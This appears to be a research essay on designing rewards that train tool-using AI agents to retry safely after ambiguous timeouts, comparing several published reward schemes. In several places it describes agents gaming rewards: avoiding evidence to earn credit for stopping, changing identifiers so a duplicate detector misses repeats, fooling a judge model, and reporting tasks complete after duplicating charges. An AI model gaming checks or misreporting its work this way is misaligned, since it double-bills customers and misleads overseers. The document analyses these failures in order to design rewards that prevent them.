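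The agent has to attach the idempotency key before it knows whether the request will time out. An exact-count reward encourages this, because after a timeout an agent without a key can average 2/3 at best, compared with 1 for an agent with a key. But the incentive is small if timeouts are rare. If 5% of writes time out, attaching a key raises the average reward by 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017 per write. A developer could strengthen the incentive by making timeouts more common in training than in production, or by giving a small bonus for attaching a key on the first attempt.

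### Judging the decision instead of the result

If the reward checks that the effect occurred exactly once, an agent that retries blindly gets full reward whenever the first request failed. Over many attempts, the retries that duplicate the effect outweigh these successes, but any single attempt may reinforce a bad decision. Mansoor and colleagues think evaluations should measure whether the agent reached the final state safely, as well as whether that state is correct.

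A reward could instead judge the decision by the evidence the agent had. RetryBench already does this for evaluation. Its rule for a justified retry requires a valid key or proof that the original request ended without effect and can have none later. Liu and colleagues didn't train a model with this rule. Used as a reward, it would give nothing for a retry made without such evidence, even if the retry happened to do no harm.

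Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6 Luna show how much the two approaches can differ. In these tests a valid key was always available, so reusing it was always the right decision. The table uses their reported counts to score the same 40 decisions per prompt in two ways. The exact count is an average over the three possible worlds.

| Description of the extra, invalid key | Exact count | Share of correct decisions |
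|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 100% | 100% |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 66% | 25% |
| "Alternative key string" | 99% | 98% |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 85% | 55% |

The exact count gives more credit than a reward for the decision, because an agent that leaves the task unresolved still has one correct effect in two of the three worlds. A reward for the decision gives that agent no credit when a safe retry was available.

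The harder question is what to reward when no retry is justified. The following scheme is a proposal based on Liu and colleagues' rule, and gives 1 point or none:

| What the evidence shows | Earns 1 point | Earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The original key is still valid | Retry with that key | Any other retry, or leaving the charge open |
| The charge failed for good | Retry | Leaving the charge open |
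| The charge went through | Report it as done | Any retry without a valid key |
| Nothing settles the question | Leave it open and report the uncertainty, or ask a human | Any retry, or reporting it as done |

This scheme rewards caution only when the agent has no safe way to finish. At the endpoint without keys, an agent that checks the list and leaves the charge open if it finds nothing would receive a reward of 1 in every world. One customer in three would still go unbilled until someone followed up, so the scheme suits payments better than urgent alerts.

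An agent could also exploit the last row by avoiding evidence. If it never queries the charge's status, it remains unclear whether the charge went through, and stopping earns full marks. The scoring program therefore has to give the point for stopping only after the agent has used the checks available to it. RetryBench avoids this problem because it presents all the evidence before a single decision, but a training environment with longer tasks would have to address it.

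A program that scores retries needs details of the tool's contract. In Limbo, each tool comes with a machine-readable contract that lists its read-back function, its lag, the action that reverses it, and the fields that identify what a write is meant to do. The program would also need details of how long the service keeps idempotency keys, whether it reserves them before starting work, and how late a request can still commit. Developers know these details for a mock endpoint they wrote but would often have to guess them for a real service, so this kind of reward is probably practical only in simulation. The agent needs the same information, or training will penalise it for failing to use a guarantee it had never seen.

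As a compromise, the program could replay each decision in every world that fits the evidence, as RetryBench does, and use the average result as the reward. A blind retry would then earn 1/3 every time instead of sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. This removes luck from the reward without requiring a rule about which decisions are justified. However, the program would still need a list of the possible worlds, and replaying long tasks several times would make training more expensive.

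### Penalising every side effect

Counting effects requires someone to specify how many the user wanted. Earlier research on side effects tried to avoid having to specify this. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) penalised an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) penalised changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Both papers tested their methods in small grid worlds.

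These penalties address damage that nobody thought to list, such as a robot breaking a vase in its path, and they work poorly for duplicate charges. Compared with doing nothing after the timeout, a retry adds one charge whether or not the customer has already paid, so the penalty would be about the same for a needed charge as for a duplicate. If the service offers refunds, a penalty on irreversible changes might also be very small for a duplicate. With payments, the user's intention is usually known, so comparing the number of charges with what the user intended is simpler and more accurate.

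### Deciding which charges are duplicates

A scoring program could check for repeated calls or repeated effects. Checking for repeated calls is easier, but an agent can evade this check by changing the call.

Trofimov and Novikov measured how well this works on the AppWorld recordings. Their rule raises an alarm if the first block of code after a crash calls the same function as a write that had already succeeded, even if the arguments differ. It found 75% of the recoveries that duplicated an effect, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But it found only 41% of all harmful recoveries, because most of those it missed did not repeat anything.

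They also tested matching by content. Comparing the exact arguments would have matched 96 of 113 duplicate writes. Most of the 17 misses came from one task, where a model repeatedly created the same address under new names. A looser comparison that ignored names matched 110, but it would also treat any two new addresses as the same address.

Both comparisons would have matched at least 250 writes that the tasks required. For example, an agent has to add the same product again after it empties a shopping cart and the shop rejects an order. A reward that penalised every repeated call would also discourage these required writes.

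No training had pushed these agents to get around the rule. If training penalised only the duplicates that the rule catches, the ones it misses could become more common. Even without a penalty, the model in Trofimov and Novikov's small pilot got three rejected repeats through by giving them new identifiers.

The program can avoid much of this by counting effects against what the user owed. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which describes a system for checking the workflows that agents propose, gives an example in which an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit a second time under a new provider key. The system rejects the second payment because it is for the same obligation as the first. This is a worked example rather than an experiment, but a scoring program could use the same principle by counting everything paid towards invoice 118, whatever the key or description.

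The program that calculates the penalty should check the total amount charged as well as the number of charges. Suppose the first 40-dollar charge went through and the agent then posts charges of 25 and 15 dollars. A program that counts only 40-dollar charges would find one, although the customer has paid 80 dollars. A program that checks only the total would let an agent pay a 40-dollar invoice in ten parts. Repeated messages are harder to detect because they have no total to check. A second language model could judge whether two emails serve the same purpose, but the agent might learn wording that fools it.

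### Duplicates that the agent refunds

If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one of the charges, Li still counts a duplicate. But a reward that gave no credit for the refund would leave the agent with no reason to repair its mistake. Agents already repair their mistakes very rarely. In Trofimov and Novikov's full sample, the problem remained at the end of the run in 49 of the 51 recoveries that included a harmful action.

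Full credit for refunded duplicates would also be a mistake, because the agent could earn 1 in all three worlds by retrying blindly, waiting, and refunding any extra charge. A smaller deduction would encourage the agent both to check first and to refund duplicates. If the deduction is 1/2 and the agent always finds and refunds the extra charge, retrying blindly averages 0.67 and checking first averages 0.83. This works only for effects that the agent can reverse, so a second email should carry the full penalty.

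The program also has to confirm that the agent reversed the right thing. Three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. A reward for cleaning up that ignored this kind of damage could encourage more of it.

### Rewarding truthful reports

An agent that stops can report the charge as uncertain or as complete. The number of charges is the same either way, so a reward based only on effects gives the agent no reason to be truthful. Agents in Limbo usually reported completion after duplicating an effect.

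Simply penalising every false "complete" would also punish honest reports after a redelivery. A bonus for reporting uncertainty would encourage the agent to call everything uncertain.

One possible solution is to ask the agent for a probability *r* that exactly one charge exists and score it with the Brier rule, which forecasters have long used:

score = 1 − (*r* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if there is exactly one charge and 0 otherwise. An agent that stops without checking will be right in two of the three worlds. If it reports 2/3, its average score is 0.78, but if it claims certainty, the average falls to 0.67. Checking the list first raises the best possible average to 0.83, because the agent can be sure when it finds the charge.

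This score should have a small weight in the total reward, because an agent that deliberately charges the customer three times can predict with certainty that there isn't exactly one charge and get a perfect score for its report.

### Three rewards that researchers have used in training

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on customer service tasks for a simulated shop. One language model looks for patterns in the agent's failures, and another writes new tasks that target them. The main reward is

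*R* = 1 if the database check and the communication check both pass, and 0 otherwise.

The database check covers the changes the task required, and the communication check covers what the agent had to tell the customer. Wang and colleagues then subtract 0.15 for each consecutive identical tool call, 0.1 for badly formatted calls, 0.5 for changing something without first authenticating the customer, and 0.0001 for each token over a limit. The model's success rate on the retail part of τ²-bench rose from 66.4% to 74.9%, versus 69.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning on general tasks. Wang and colleagues were comparing ways of choosing tasks, so the results don't show what the deductions contributed.

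Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, had AI agents build 85 simulated services with 842 tools. Their reward is

*R* = *αR*(trajectory) + (1 − *α*)*R*(state) − *γP*(length)

The trajectory term measures how well the agent's calls match a reference solution, the state term compares the final databases, and the last term penalises long sequences of calls. Of five values of *α* from 0 to 1, 0.5 worked best, with 41.4% accuracy on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. Using the trajectory or state term alone gave worse results. A 4-billion-parameter model that first learned from examples and then trained with this reward improved from 33.5% to 48.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

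Only Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained with tool failures. Each call has a 40% chance of failing or returning corrupted data, and in some tasks the environment also blocks certain tools for good. The reward is

*R* = eff × rep if the agent completes the task

*R* = 0.3 × (matched actions / required actions) × rep otherwise

Here eff is an efficiency discount that starts at 1, falls by 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth, and never drops below 0.3. The repetition factor, rep, starts at 1, drops to 0.5 once the agent has made the same call three times, and drops to 0 after four.

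During training, the model's prompt also contained advice on recovery and statistics on how often earlier attempts had succeeded after each type of error. Chen and colleagues then tested the model without this advice on 402 new shop tasks with failures, and found that training had raised success from 20.1% to 26.4%. With the advice, the untrained model reached 36.9% and the trained model reached 40.8%. Performance on tasks without failures hardly changed. Each figure comes from a single training run.

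### Whether these rewards catch a second charge

Xu and colleagues' reward is the most likely to detect an unsafe retry, because an extra charge in the database makes the final state differ from the reference. When *α* is 0.5, the agent's calls can still earn it up to half the reward. The reward would also fail to detect a repeated effect that leaves the database unchanged.

It is unclear whether SENTINEL's reward penalises a duplicate charge. A scoring program that only confirms the required changes would pass a run with two charges, while one that compares the whole database would not. The reward may miss the duplicate, because Wang and colleagues worked with the retail part of τ²-bench, and Trofimov and Novikov report that this benchmark's scorer accepts a duplicated refund.

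In Chen and colleagues' environment, calls that time out never execute, so retrying a timed-out write can't duplicate it. They call this a simplifying assumption. The tools also write data and the agent can earn the reward by retrying, so the setup has all the features suspected of teaching unsafe retries. They also prompt the model to retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. They didn't test the trained model on ambiguous timeouts, so it's unclear whether it learned to retry unsafely.

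Duplicates can still occur in the benchmark because about 14% of calls execute but return missing, outdated or wrong data. If an agent books something, gets back an empty confirmation and books again, it has made a real duplicate. The benchmark's check determines whether this lowers the reward.

### What a read-back or a retry costs

The penalties apply to repeated calls regardless of their effects. SENTINEL deducts 0.15 for an identical call, so it penalises a retry with the same key and details, which is the safest choice. It deducts nothing for a retry with a reworded description, although that is more likely to charge the customer again.

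The same penalty does give the agent some reason to check before retrying. A lookup between the two attempts avoids the penalty because the attempts are no longer consecutive. Even if the database check ignored duplicates, an agent that checked before retrying would earn 1, while one that retried blindly would earn 0.85. But any other call between the attempts would also avoid the penalty, so the agent might learn to insert a useless one.

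Chen and colleagues' repetition factor doesn't reduce the reward for a first retry, and one retry is enough to charge a customer twice. The factor could also penalise careful checking. If an agent makes the same call four times to query a list of charges that is slow to update, its reward is 0 even if it then does everything right.

| Reward | Does it catch a duplicate write? | Cost of one read-back | Cost of one identical retry |
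|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Unclear | None, apart from extra tokens | 0.15 |
| Xu and colleagues | Usually, if the database changes | Length penalty and perhaps a poorer match | Length penalty and perhaps a poorer match |
| Chen and colleagues | Timed-out writes can't cause one | None up to turn 12, then 0.02 | None up to turn 12, then 0.02 |

SENTINEL and BENCH2ROBUST both penalise a read-back only slightly. SENTINEL deducts 0.02 for 200 tokens over the limit, and BENCH2ROBUST deducts the same for one turn past its limit. But even a small penalty can discourage checking in BENCH2ROBUST, because a lookup after a timeout never prevents a duplicate there. The trained agent averaged 13.4 steps on tasks with failures, so an extra turn would often have fallen past the limit.

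Xu and colleagues may discourage checks more strongly, because they removed redundant calls from their reference solutions. A read-back is redundant in an environment where every reply arrives, so an agent that makes one has an extra call that matches nothing in the reference. Xu and colleagues also marked the arguments that don't affect whether a call is correct. A scoring program could use such marks to recognise that a retry with different wording in those arguments repeats the same charge.

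### Rewards for stopping

Chen and colleagues included tasks in which every useful tool stays blocked, so the agent should give up and escalate. Their reward has no bonus for doing so, because they feared it would teach the agent to stop too early. In one training run, the escalation rate rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after these tasks appeared, but they don't treat this as evidence that the agent had learned when to stop. They warn that training for persistence could lead to excessive retries against real services, and say the efficiency discount and repetition factor are meant to limit this.

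Their environment itself blocks the tools, so a program could identify the affected tasks and reward stopping only in those. That would address their concern about early stopping, but it wouldn't be enough for payments. An agent can usually tell a blocked tool from a temporary failure only by trying again. Retrying is harmless in an environment where failed calls never execute, but after an ambiguous timeout on a $40 charge, it may bill the customer twice.
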